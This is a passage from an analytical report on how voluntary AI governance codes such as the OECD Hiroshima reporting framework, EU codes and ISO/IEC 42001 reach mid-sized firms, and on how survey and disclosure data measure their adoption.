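Whether forty-four organisations is a lot depends on how many could have reported. To be eligible, an organisation must develop or deploy AI, which the OECD defines broadly, and be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. Most companies in Europe and North America that use AI would qualify.

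The share of EU enterprises with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest of survey results from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 17.2% of small enterprises, 28.6% of medium-sized ones and 57.7% of large ones used it in 2025. Mid-sized firms include firms from both the medium-sized and large groups, so probably between three and six in ten of them were using AI in Ireland that year. For the US, *Unmitigated?* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which use among companies with 250 or more employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, when the figure for all businesses was 22%.

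Denmark is a good test case because a larger share of its firms use AI than in any other EU country, 42% in 2025 according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). One Danish organisation, Milestone, is on the OECD list. It reported in October 2025 and had not renewed by 30 November 2026. If Denmark had only 10,000 firms with ten or more employees, about 4,200 would be using AI, and Milestone would be 0.02% of those. Denmark certainly has more firms than that, so the true share is smaller.

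That comparison is harsh, since most of the 4,200 will be using AI for tasks like the haulier's résumé sorting, and nobody expects a report from them. A fairer comparison would count only firms that build AI into what they sell, like the software house or the claims firm, but Eurostat's headline figure does not separate them. If such firms made up 1% of the Danish users, there would be at least 42 of them, and Denmark's share would still be under 3%.

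AI use does not explain which countries' organisations report, either. Finland and Sweden have the second and third highest rates of AI use in the EU, at 37.8% and 35%, but no organisations on the list. Ireland also has none. Romania has the lowest rate, at 5.2%, but the Romanian organisation MGOIT has reported in both years.

With numbers this small, percentages are almost meaningless. One more Danish report would double Denmark's share.

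### Other registers

Comparing the OECD's total with those of other codes is tempting, but the entries stand for different things.

| Register | Size and date | What an entry establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima pledges | 55 named organisations, May 2026 | The organisation said it would report |
| Hiroshima reports | 44 organisations, 30 November 2026 | It published answers, which the OECD did not verify |
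| Canada's generative AI code | 46 signatories, June 2026 | It signed at some point since 2023 |
| EU AI Pact | More than 230 companies, December 2025 or later | It made at least three pledges |
| EU general-purpose AI code | 21 full signatories, 9 September 2026 | A provider, or a possible future one, signed |
| EU code on AI-generated content | 266 signatories, 18 November 2026 | It signed up to a way of meeting a legal duty |
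| ISO/IEC 42001 | No total in ISO's survey for 2024 | An auditor examined a management system |

*Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) announced six new signatories in March 2025, which brought the Canadian register to 46. It still had 46 names in June 2026. About ten of them are not businesses in the ordinary sense, including three AI research institutes, a charity for blind people and the body that regulates Quebec's real estate brokers. The government does not ask signatories to report regularly, so no one can calculate a renewal rate, and the register does not distinguish a firm that signed in 2023 and forgot about it from one that reviews its measures every quarter.

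The AI Pact's list is longer, and over half of its companies have pledged more than the three core actions. The European Commission invited participants to report publicly on their progress after 12 months, but the list doesn't show which of them did. Like the OECD's list, it attracts firms that sell help with compliance, including the certification bodies BSI, DEKRA and DNV, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

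Some companies also appear on more than one register. Eleven of the 44 organisations on the OECD list have signed the AI Pact, and four of the five Canadian organisations on it have signed Canada's code. Adding the registers together would therefore overstate the number of adopters.

The total number of signatories to the general-purpose AI code does not show which firms were added or removed, or why. Euronews reported 26 signatories on the first day, 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 28 on 17 April 2026. By 1 August that year there were 21, because the Commission had removed eight lesser-known names, among them Accexible, Lawise, Cyber Institute and Virtuo Turing, and added one, AI Studio Delta. It gave no reason beside the list. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so the eight may have chosen to leave, or the Commission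 may have decided that they did not belong.

There is some reason to suspect the latter. The code is for providers of general-purpose models, which few small firms are, but the European Commission also lets a "potential future provider" sign. A signature is therefore no evidence that a firm has such a model, and several of the eight quite possibly never did. The Commission's list of 9 September was unchanged from August, with xAI still signed up only to the safety chapter. That list alone did not show that a quarter of April's signatories had gone. Saving a dated copy of any register is useful because the organisation that runs it may not keep a public history.

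The code of practice on AI-generated content, the newest of these codes, has the most signatories. It helps companies meet the AI Act's duties to mark and label such material, and the marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these 266, 219 signed the section for deployers. About half of the July signatories were small and recent companies, a far larger share than in any other register covered here. The obvious difference is that this code helps companies comply with a law. A small advertising agency has to label its AI images anyway, so signing adds little work and gives it some certainty about what counts as compliance. The number of signatories may therefore mostly reflect the legal requirement rather than enthusiasm for a voluntary code.

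This total may include the same decision more than once. Seven local offices of the advertising network McCann, including those in Belgrade and Zagreb, count as seven signatories, and the Universal Media agencies add another seven. If each group made a single decision, those 14 entries represent two decisions. On the OECD list, by contrast, a company such as Hitachi appears once, however many subsidiaries it has.

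Certificates should be the strongest evidence of adoption, because an outsider has examined how the firm works, but they are also the hardest to count. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of ISO's annual count, covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It lists 96,709 certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001), covering 179,877 sites. A certificate applies to a stated scope, which may be one site or many, and a company can certify one division and put the logo on the whole firm's website.

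The market for AI certificates is also very new. Japan has more organisations on the OECD list than any other country, but ISMS-AC (2026), which accredits certifiers there, approved its first two for ISO/IEC 42001 only on 14 January 2026. Around 8,470 organisations hold information security certificates under the same body. A low count of Japanese AI certificates this year would reflect the shortage of approved certifiers as much as any lack of interest. Early holders are not typical either. When KPMG Canada (2026) announced its certification, it said the experience would help it advise clients facing the same questions.

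### Firms that follow a code without registering

Registers may miss the firms that matter most, those that follow a code without being listed. The software house could follow NIST's framework in full, or the haulier could work through Australia's six practices, and neither would appear on a register because those instruments don't have one. The claims firm could take all the relevant Hiroshima actions and decide that a public report was not worth the compliance manager's time. A code could therefore influence many more firms than its register lists.

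The objection is right in principle, and there is a little evidence for it. In figures published by BSI, 26% of business leaders reported that their organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, which is far more than the number of firms on any register. But BSI sells certification to that standard, so it has an interest in a large figure, and "taking steps" could mean anything from holding a meeting to completing a full internal audit. The same respondents might have answered differently if they had been asked to produce evidence, such as a risk assessment.

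Another way to look for unregistered followers is to read what companies publish. Saeri and colleagues searched the websites of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, used a language model to screen nearly 14,000 results, and had people make the final choice of 539 documents. They then coded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none. Acknowledging that a risk exists is close to the least that any of these codes asks for. If most very large companies don't do even that in public, it is unlikely that many firms are quietly following the codes in full.

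Saeri and colleagues add that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it. This matters more for mid-sized firms, which publish far less than the companies in the study's sample. A search of the claims firm's website would find nothing about AI risk, even if its staff checked the assistant's work carefully.

The true number of followers could also be lower than the number on the register, though, because the OECD does not check whether registered organisations follow the code. Some of the 44 may do less than the claims firm, which does not report.

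An insurer judging only the claims firm can check whether it is on the OECD list. If it is, the insurer has a document to read and ask questions about. If it isn't, the insurer has learned almost nothing, because so few firms of any kind are listed, and should ask the firm directly for its risk assessment and fault log.

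## Tracing how a code reaches a mid-sized firm

Two firms on the same register may have come to the code in different ways. An official may have invited one, while the other needed something to attach to a customer's questionnaire. The first may lose interest when the official changes jobs, but the second will have to answer the same customer next year.

*The Iron Cage Revisited*, by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), is the standard account of how such practices spread. It identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike: compulsion, imitation and professional norms. Compulsion comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government or a large customer, and ranges from laws to informal expectations. Organisations imitate one another when they are unsure what to do, and they tend to copy those that look successful. Professional norms spread as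 staff who took the same courses and belong to the same associations carry similar ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

All three pressures could act on the claims firm. An insurer might write a rule on AI into its contract, the compliance manager might borrow from KDDI's Hiroshima report, and a new data-protection officer might bring a checklist from a previous job. DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that the pressures mix in practice. They also argued that organisations can become more alike without becoming better at their work. A code could therefore reach every supplier in the insurance trade without reducing errors in claims.

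### The Tokyo interviews

The most direct evidence on why organisations joined the Hiroshima reporting framework comes from Japan. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 of the 19 organisations that reported in the first round, online in April and May 2025. Interviews usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes, with one or two people who had drafted the company's report. The interviewees answered as individuals, and the researchers published their answers anonymously. In June, most of the interviewees met officials and academics in Tokyo to discuss the findings.

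Seven of the companies were Japanese (KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten) and four American (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). They had written their reports for five kinds of reader:

- international bodies such as the OECD, which can give a company recognition abroad
- ministries, regulators and legislators, whom it may hope to influence
- business customers and technical partners, who want detail for purchasing decisions
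- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs
- its own staff

Many interviewees valued the questionnaire's effect on their own staff, even when they had written their answers for outsiders, because it made departments compare what they were doing and agree on who was responsible. Several Japanese companies also found this coordination the hardest part. At a public event in November 2025, described in Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, Momoko Hosono of Fujitsu said she had acted as a go-between for research, ethics, quality, security and overseas offices, which had different priorities. Akitsugu Ito of Rakuten said the exercise showed that many existing IT controls could also be used for AI.

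The claims firm would gain less from this, since perhaps three of its 180 staff need to agree. The first two audiences would also matter little to it. Large companies employ people to talk to ministries and the OECD, and those people can use a report in their discussions.

Ema and colleagues wrote to the other eight reporters through their contact forms but could not arrange interviews, in some cases because nobody replied. The eight included Anthropic, the Canadian company TELUS, and all five first-round reporters that Bogen and colleagues classed as micro or medium-sized (West Lake, Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai, Fayston Preparatory School and MGOIT). All 11 companies that took part were large in that classification. Preferred Networks probably has fewer than 1,000 employees, but it develops its own models, so its reasons may differ from those of a downstream firm.

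The interviews therefore don't show why a smaller organisation joined or whether any customer had asked it to. They also can't show why other firms looked at the questionnaire and gave up, because everyone the researchers spoke to had finished it.

ABEJA, a Japanese AI company that Bogen and colleagues class as medium-sized, reported later in 2025. At the November event its representative, Naohiro Furukawa, said that a key trigger for joining was an invitation from Arisa Ema, who led the interviews. Furukawa had been the only person responsible for AI governance at ABEJA since 2020, and working through the questions brought up points he had overlooked. This benefit, one person checking his own work, is closer to what the claims firm could expect than Fujitsu's negotiations between departments. Still, Furukawa was giving a one-minute talk at an event promoting the framework, and the organiser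 had recruited him.

### Recruitment by governments and trade bodies

An invitation like Ema's is the simplest channel. Officials, academics and trade associations approach organisations they already know, and the organisation gains goodwill and some publicity. Ema suggested at the same event that a mention on the Japanese ministry's website could be an incentive.

Governments have built a network for this purpose. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process, began in May 2024, and the Partners' Community, for companies and other organisations, followed in February 2025. By October 2025 the Friends Group had 57 countries and one region, and the Partners' Community had 26 organisations, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.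 By March 2026 they had grown to 66 countries and regions and 38 organisations, and the Friends Group (2026) had published an action plan of workshops, seminars and training courses.

The organisations leading those projects include Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, NTT, the World Bank and several ministries, but no ordinary mid-sized business. Fayston, the Korean school, is comparing the reporting framework with the rules that schools already follow. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations in 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia and Nigeria, were ineligible to report, so a workshop there could persuade a company to fill in a form that the OECD would not accept.

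A code may also reach a mid-sized firm through its parent company. In its contribution to the plan, NTT offered to share what it has learned from running AI governance across the nearly 1,000 companies in its group. A 300-person subsidiary has to follow its parent's rules even if its staff don't know about the G7 code.

Japanese officials recruited companies patiently. NEC and NTT helped test the questionnaire in 2024, and SoftBank joined the Partners' Community before submitting its own report. At the November event, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the ministry, acknowledged that having to write in English was a considerable burden for Japanese companies and thanked Ema's group for its Japanese handbook.

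France moved faster, gaining all ten of its reporters in the year of its G7 presidency. The OECD launched the new questionnaire there at an event run by Tech7, a group of technology trade associations from the G7 countries. The French government's press kit, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), includes getting developers to publish how they manage risk among the ministers' aims. It does not explain how officials found the firms. Its help for small businesses, a tool for judging whether AI would be useful to them, comes under a different priority. A French haulier could therefore use that tool and never come across the Hiroshima code.

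A firm's contact with the process is easy to mistake for adoption of the code. In March 2026, AGRIST, a maker of farm robots in rural Miyazaki, exhibited its harvesting robot at the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo with help from Microsoft Japan (AGRIST, 2026). The exhibit gave a small company an audience of ministers but did not commit it to following any of the code.

Trade associations may be better placed to reach ordinary suppliers. Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, argued at the November event that companies should discuss the AI risks specific to their sector without competing over them, and gave insurance as an example. The institute had started with working groups on healthcare and robotics. An insurance group could reach the claims firm through its customers, who could tell it more about wrongful refusals than the G7 does.

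### National guidance

Governments also adapt international codes for businesses that are unlikely to read the originals. In Japan, two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, with separate advice for companies that develop AI, provide services built on it or use it in their work. The guidelines include checklists and refer organisations involved with advanced systems to the Hiroshima principles. If the claims firm were in Osaka, its compliance manager would start with the advice for providers, and the insurers would start with the advice for users.

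Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, gives this guidance some legal backing. Under the Act, transparency is a basic principle and companies are expected to co-operate with government measures on AI. There are no fines, but the government can investigate harmful cases and advise the companies involved. According to Tokyo College, Ema told companies that a Hiroshima report does not directly count as compliance with the Act, though it can help them prepare for possible disclosure requirements. Japanese firms therefore have a reason to produce a written account, but they risk little if it is vague.

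Australia's route is different because the Hiroshima code barely features in it. A firm that follows the National AI Centre's six practices will still do much of what the code recommends for deployers, such as naming someone responsible and testing before release. But Australian surveys suggest that many more firms agree with such advice than act on it.

Guidance written in a firm's own language and for its role can reach the haulier as well as the claims firm, but only if somebody looks for it. An owner who thinks of the résumé software as an ordinary subscription probably won't look.

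### Customers

A customer can put a condition in the contract or send a questionnaire even if the supplier has shown no interest in a code, and a supplier that doesn't respond risks losing the work.

There is little direct evidence that buyers ask for Hiroshima reports, and most of it comes from sellers. Some interviewees in the Tokyo study wrote their reports to help customers with purchasing decisions and vendor assessments. Muneki Nemoto of NTT said that more companies had consulted NTT since it began presenting its work at events. Neither example shows a buyer making a report a condition of business. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues proposed that large buyers give weight to reports, which suggests that the practice was not common. There is also little evidence that buyers demand alignment with the OECD principles, which nobody certifies.

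The evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 is better, and Microsoft is the clearest case. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), suppliers declare what data they handle, then either attest to their own compliance or bring in an independent assessor. Schellman, a firm that carries out such assessments, reports in *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) that the March 2026 version of Microsoft's requirements has 63 items, and that Microsoft consolidated and refined the section on AI systems.

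Commentators disagree about how firmly Microsoft requires the certificate. Chris Lippert, a director at Schellman, wrote that suppliers with sensitive AI uses, such as those with legal or psychological effects on people, would have to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Drata's *Microsoft Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program v11 Overview* instead lists the certificate among those that can replace an independent assessment. A supplier would have to check with Microsoft. Either way, a very large buyer gives weight to an AI standard when dealing with its suppliers, some of which will be mid-sized.

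Older supplier codes show what can happen next. From the 1990s on, clothing and toy brands required factories to follow codes on wages, hours and safety. The 2003 World Bank study *Strengthening Implementation of Corporate Social Responsibility in Global Supply Chains* found that having so many separate buyers' codes was causing inefficiency and confusion among suppliers. The claims firm could have the same problem on a smaller scale if eight insurers each send their own AI questionnaire. Each form would take the compliance manager a day or two, none of it spent checking summaries.

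Some suppliers only pretended to comply. Niklas Egels-Zandén (2007) arranged unannounced interviews with workers at nine Chinese factories that supplied Swedish toy retailers. All nine breached some of the retailers' standards, and most breached the majority, although they had satisfied the retailers' inspectors. The factories kept one set of practices for inspection and another for production, a clear example of decoupling.

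What a firm does with a code depends partly on its customers. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) found that Chinese firms certified to ISO 9000, the quality-management standard, chose how seriously to apply it according to what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. A firm that used the standard every day could therefore hold the same certificate as one that consulted the manual only before audits.

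A questionnaire alone does not change how a supplier's factory runs, but practice sometimes changed when buyers helped suppliers to work differently. Greg Distelhorst, Jens Hainmueller and Richard Locke (2017) examined Nike's effort to spread lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and delay, among its clothing suppliers. In data from more than 300 factories in 11 countries, adopting it was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in breaches of labour standards, chiefly on wages and hours. The effect on health and safety was weak.

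The insurer receives the AI assistant's summaries every day and can compare them with the original files, whereas a toy retailer can't tell from a doll how long anyone at the factory worked to make it. But the insurer can't check some things this way, such as who at the claims firm can open the files.

### The model supplier's terms

The laboratory that rents out the model also sets rules through its terms of use, which every paying customer, however small, must accept to get access.

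These terms seldom mention a government code, but they can cover the same ground. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, lists insurance, law, finance and employment among high-risk areas, where customers must tell people that AI was involved and have a qualified person review the output. Anthropic limited these duties to output that reaches consumers. As worded, the rule would not cover a summary on a claims handler's screen, but it might cover a refusal letter that the assistant drafted for a claimant.

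Such a rule is more specific than most of the code, and the supplier can enforce it by closing the account. However, the laboratory sees only the traffic to its model. It can detect someone asking for help with fraud, but it cannot tell whether a claims handler read the summary or clicked past it. The terms are therefore better at stopping forbidden uses than at ensuring that permitted ones go well.

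### Certifiers, consultants and lawyers

Mid-sized firms often learn about a new rule from someone who sells help with it. Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025), a legal blog post, introduced companies to the Hiroshima questionnaire within weeks of its launch. G&Institute's *New Issue Brief Breaks Down OECD's Guidelines*, from a consultancy, did the same for the OECD's due diligence guidance and explained how it relates to existing laws. Such advice spreads professional norms through the newsletters and seminars that compliance managers already follow.

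A rule can become stricter in the retelling. Chizari (2026), in a blog post for an Australian IT firm titled *WA went first on AI law. The EU went hardest*, told local businesses that Microsoft's certification rule allowed no alternative path and no exception for small suppliers. Drata's account of the rule is much less strict. A firm that never sells to Microsoft might read the Australian post and pay for a certificate that none of its customers wants.

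Certification still brings more of a code into a firm than advice does, because the firm has to assign responsibilities and keep records that an auditor will look at. But a consultant can write most of those records. If the claims firm's risk assessment discusses "customers" and never mentions claimants, someone probably adapted it from another client's.

### Investors

Investors could in principle reach firms that governments miss. Nemoto reported that NTT had received more inquiries from institutional investors in Japan and abroad since it began talking about its AI governance. One person in the Tokyo interviews thought companies would have a strong reason to report if shareholders came to value the framework. Ema and colleagues proposed presenting it at investor events. They had in mind the rise of ESG investment, which had pushed companies to do more on social responsibility.

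All of this concerns large listed companies. A firm with 180 employees more often has a founder, a bank and perhaps a private-equity fund. The fund could ask for an AI risk assessment before buying in, and the founder would take the request seriously. But the interviews include no example of this, so for mid-sized firms this channel is only a possibility.

### Expected law

Some firms adopt a voluntary code to prepare for a law or to help shape it. Miho Naganuma of NEC gave both reasons at the Tokyo event. NEC thought the Hiroshima discussions were likely to match future Japanese policy, and it wanted industry's views included from the design stage. Other interviewees hoped that one report would eventually satisfy several countries' rules. The OECD encourages that hope in its article *Bridging frameworks*, which describes where the new questionnaire and the EU's instruments overlap and differ.

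A small supplier is unlikely to influence legislation, but it may well adopt a code to prepare for it, as many small signatories of the EU's labelling code have done. This motive weakens when legislation becomes less likely. Chizari takes Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 to mean that the country will not pass a dedicated AI Act. If so, an Australian firm that adopted the guardrails only to get ahead of legislation has lost its reason to maintain them.

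### Which channels carry practice

Few firms will find the Hiroshima code on their own. About half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues knew of the reporting framework but not in detail. The researchers had recruited them through professional networks and mailing lists on AI, so awareness among hauliers must be far lower. The channels through which a code reaches a firm differ in whether the firm must already have heard of it and in how much work they create for the firm.

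| Channel | Sign that it operated | Can it reach a firm that has never heard of the code? | What it usually carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | An invitation or event shortly before adoption; several firms from one country reporting together | Only if recruiters know the firm | A report, sometimes a useful internal review |
| National guidance | The guidance's headings or role names in the firm's policy | Yes, if someone looks for advice | Wording; practice where staff use the checklists |
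| Customers | A questionnaire or contract clause older than the policy | Yes | Practice if the customer checks; otherwise wording |
| Model supplier's terms | The supplier's limits repeated in the product's instructions | Yes | A few specific restrictions |
| Certifiers | An audit date and a stated scope | Yes, usually after a customer asks | Routines and records |
| Consultants and lawyers | Phrases that also appear in other clients' policies | Yes | Mostly wording |
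| Investors | A question in the papers for a loan or share sale | Possibly | Disclosure |
| Expected law | A policy that cites a legal article or deadline | Yes | Practice, if the firm believes the duty is coming |

Recruitment is the only channel in the table that reliably delivers the Hiroshima code under its own name, and it reaches organisations that ministries and professors already know. The channels that reach everyone else tend to drop the name. An insurer might ask for an error log in its questionnaire without mentioning the G7, and the claims firm would start keeping one without knowing it was carrying out action 2. A ministry that looked only for the code's name would miss this, but counting every error log as a result of the code would credit it with changes the insurer brought about.

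Customers look like the strongest channel for a downstream firm, since they can approach it without being asked and can check what they receive. The evidence that they do this for AI still comes mostly from Microsoft's programme, so this judgement rests more on how older supplier codes worked than on anything yet observed in AI. It also applies poorly to the haulier, whose customers care about deliveries and are unlikely to ask how it sorts job applications. The only guidance to reach such a firm may be its software vendor's terms and an employment lawyer's newsletter.

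An observer with access to the firm can often tell from dates whether a code led to a practice. Suppose an insurer asked the claims firm in a January 2026 questionnaire how it checked its summaries, the weekly checks began in March, and the compliance manager first heard of the Hiroshima code at a webinar in June. The autumn report would describe the checks accurately, but the code would have had nothing to do with them. If the webinar had come before the checks, the code might have prompted them, and the observer could then ask the two claims specialists who told them to start.

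## Comparing what firms say with what they do

Someone with access to the claims firm can watch the weekly checks and compare them with its report. Most people who have to judge adoption have no such access, so they list the practices a code calls for, count how many each firm claims to follow, and look for further evidence that it follows them. The result depends largely on what they accept as that evidence. Researchers can survey firms or count the disclosures firms publish. Inspecting a firm's records would be better than either, but there seems to be no published inspection of how mid-sized firms handle AI.

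### The Australian index

The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), by the research company Fifth Quadrant, comes closest to a test on mid-sized firms. It is the source of the 78% and 29% that Maddocks quoted. In April and May 2025, Fifth Quadrant ran a 15-minute online survey of 418 people who set or strongly influence AI strategy in Australian organisations with 20 or more employees. All the organisations used AI or were introducing it, and just over half (214) had between 100 and 999 employees.

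The questionnaire listed 45 practices, which Fifth Quadrant matched to the ten guardrails of Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. A practice earned two points if it was in place, one if it was planned and none otherwise. The practices fall into five groups (accountability, safety, fairness, transparency and explainability). A firm's score for each group is the share of available points it earned, scaled to 20, and the five scores add up to a total out of 100.

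This rule gives generous credit for plans. A firm that planned all 45 practices but had carried out none would score 50, which would put it in the group that Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing". The rule also gives some practices more weight than others, because the groups of practices differ in size. A firm earns 3.3 points for writing an explanation of how its AI reaches decisions, one of six explainability practices, but only 1.5 for naming somebody responsible for the AI, one of 13 accountability practices.

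The average score was 43 out of 100. The figures for each group of firms imply that the average organisation had about 14 of the 45 practices in place, which would earn roughly 32 points. The other 11 or so points came from plans. The average organisation was therefore following about a third of the practices, which is less than its score suggests.

| Employees | Organisations | Average score | Share scoring 70 or more |
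|---|---|---|---|
| 20–99 | 97 | 40 | 9% |
| 100–249 | 97 | 41 | 7% |
| 250–999 | 117 | 45 | 9% |
| 1,000 or more | 107 | 47 | 21% |

The seven-point gap between the smallest and largest organisations amounts to about three practices, 13 against 16. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the standard deviation within each size class is about 20 points, so chance alone could move the average of 100 firms by about four points either way. The seven-point gap is probably real, but the difference between 40 and 41 and the one-point fall since 2024 are too small to distinguish from chance. Experience seems to matter more than size. Organisations that had used AI for at least four years averaged 54, against 42 for the rest, and large organisations were about three times as likely as the smallest to have used it that long.

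Fifth Quadrant also asked respondents to rate their own performance on most of the guardrails, then compared the ratings with the practices they had in place. On human oversight, 58% gave themselves at least 8 out of 10, but only 23% had the matching practice. This is the most quoted result, but it is usually worded too strongly. Fifth Quadrant's press release, *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025), reported that only 23% had "fully implemented human oversight". The questionnaire item covered only oversight measures suited to systems that learn or act autonomously.

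Another item, on mechanisms that let a person intervene in critical AI decisions, fits the confidence question better, and 37% of organisations had such mechanisms. The claims firm, whose customers' staff decide every claim, could tick this item and reasonably leave the narrower one blank. Using this item shrinks the gap from 35 points to 21. That is still serious, because at least one organisation in five felt highly confident about human control without having a mechanism for it.

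Fifth Quadrant's published gap of 33 points for testing and monitoring also needs correcting. The figures printed beside it give gaps of 20 points (54% confident, 34% with the practice) and 25 points (56% confident, 31% with the practice).

The most worrying finding for downstream firms is that few organisations check vendors' claims about AI performance. Two-thirds of the organisations (67%) used AI systems from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed such a claim, the least common of the 45 practices. Even if those 21% were all vendors' customers, fewer than a third of customers had made an assessment.

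#### Standards on paper

The index's chapter on standards comes closest to measuring adoption in the sense of taking on a code. When asked which AI standards or guidelines they had in place, 94% of respondents named at least one. The most common were Australia's AI Ethics Principles (46%) and the organisation's own guidelines (43%). About a third named ISO's AI management standard, and about a third named the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Respondents could have counted a standard as "in place" whether their organisation held an audited certificate or only had a copy of the document.

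The lowest-scoring group contains 70 organisations with fewer than 25 points. They had an average of four or five of the 45 practices in place, yet 81% reported having AI standards or guidelines. In this group, a firm's claim to have a standard gives almost no information about whether it names an owner, tests its systems or records faults. All 50 organisations in the highest-scoring group had standards, and they averaged 32 or 33 practices. A ministry that counted firms with standards would miss this sevenfold difference in the number of practices.

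Fifth Quadrant is more optimistic about standards, arguing that they give organisations strategic clarity. Among organisations with standards, 95% had an AI strategy, compared with 83% of those without. But only 26 organisations had no standards, so the difference amounts to about three firms. A one-time survey also can't establish whether standards led to strategies or well-organised firms acquired both.

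#### The 2026 follow-up

Fifth Quadrant turned the index into an online tool that any organisation can use to assess itself. Nearly 250 did so, according to the company's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, and they averaged 44. The company takes the closeness of this figure to the survey average of 43 as a sign that both are about right. But the self-assessed scores were more spread out, with 31% of organisations in the lowest group and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey.

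Organisations that assessed themselves were more likely than those in the survey to have engaged their leaders on responsible AI (53% against 28%) and to have set up a governance committee (45% against 33%). They were less likely to have a remedy for members of the public harmed by an AI system (21% against 30%) or to have reviewed data and algorithms for bias (32% against 41%). Only 20% had robust processes for spotting unintended consequences and model drift, meaning a decline in performance over time, once a system was live.

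Users of the self-assessment tool reported fewer of the harder controls than the survey's paid panel members, perhaps because people who fill in a form to learn where they stand have less reason to flatter themselves. They rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, while the survey's respondents rated their ability to build a responsible system at 7.4. However, organisations that seek out such a tool are unusual, and Fifth Quadrant does not break the results down by size. The follow-up supports the broad pattern that firms adopt committees before controls, but it is weak evidence for any particular percentage.

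#### Who pays for the index

The Australian government's industry department sponsored the 2025 index through the National AI Centre, which also publishes the country's guidance on responsible AI. Fifth Quadrant owns the index jointly with Catriona Wallace, who had the original idea. Fifth Quadrant also sells help with responsible AI, and its article on the follow-up ends by inviting readers to see how it moves organisations "from commitment to control". It therefore gains commercially when firms believe they have a gap to close, which is a reason for caution about how it words its headlines. However, it has published enough detail for outsiders to redo most of the calculations.

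### What large companies disclose

The largest study of published statements is the AI Company Data Initiative, run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Its first results, published in *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers ranked companies by market value and headcount within each sector, so the sample consists of large firms.

A language model read each company's annual reports, web pages and policies and filled in a standard questionnaire, answering only where a document was explicit. When a document was vague, the researchers recorded "insufficient information", which kept them from crediting companies with practices they had only hinted at. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

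Companies reported intentions for AI more often than controls on it. The most common item was a public AI strategy, at 43.7%, and 40% of companies reported that the board or a committee oversees AI. Only 31% mentioned a team or other resource for AI governance, 12.4% a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% a formal register of their AI models. 72% reported no impact assessment of any kind for AI.

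In *Responsible AI in practice*, a study by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, 13% of companies align themselves with a formal governance framework such as the EU's AI Act or NIST's. The launch notice gives "one in ten", which looks like loose rounding. The study also gives 28.7% in one place, but this appears to be an error, since the same number appears a few pages later as the answer to a different question. The sector figures support 13% over both alternatives. Aligned companies in the five sectors with published rates already make up about 9% of the whole sample. A total of 10% would therefore require almost no aligned companies among the roughly 1,500 in the other six sectors. A total of 28.7% would require those six sectors to have a higher combined rate than communications, which has the highest rate of any sector at 34.4%, but most of them are below 15%.

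Even the 13% figure overstates the reach of voluntary codes, because 53% of the companies that publicly named a framework named the AI Act, which is a law. Only 12% of them named NIST's framework and 10% named ISO's AI standards, which is fewer than 2% of all the companies in each case.

Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that 32% of the 100 largest listed companies acknowledged no AI risk. A single sentence recognising that a risk exists was enough to count as acknowledgement, even if the company had no policy and described no response. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 62%, and the true share probably lies between 54% and 70%. That estimate combines all of the top 100 with a random 100 of the other 900, each of which counts nine times. The researchers emailed 178 companies to invite corrections; 173 of the emails arrived, and 16 companies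 replied.

Companies that acknowledged risks focused on a few. Among the top 100, 41% mentioned discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, and 29% fraud. Only 18% acknowledged that AI systems may be unreliable, and 6% that people may rely on them too much, although almost all of these companies use AI in their work or products. Both risks are central to the claims firm's product, so large companies' reports would be poor models for its own report.

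Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk and 68 named a risk, but they rarely said which measure addressed which risk. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each measure to the risk it addressed, but gave up because the companies provided too little detail. For example, an outsider who reads that a company "tests its models rigorously" cannot tell whether the tests look for discrimination, security holes or neither.

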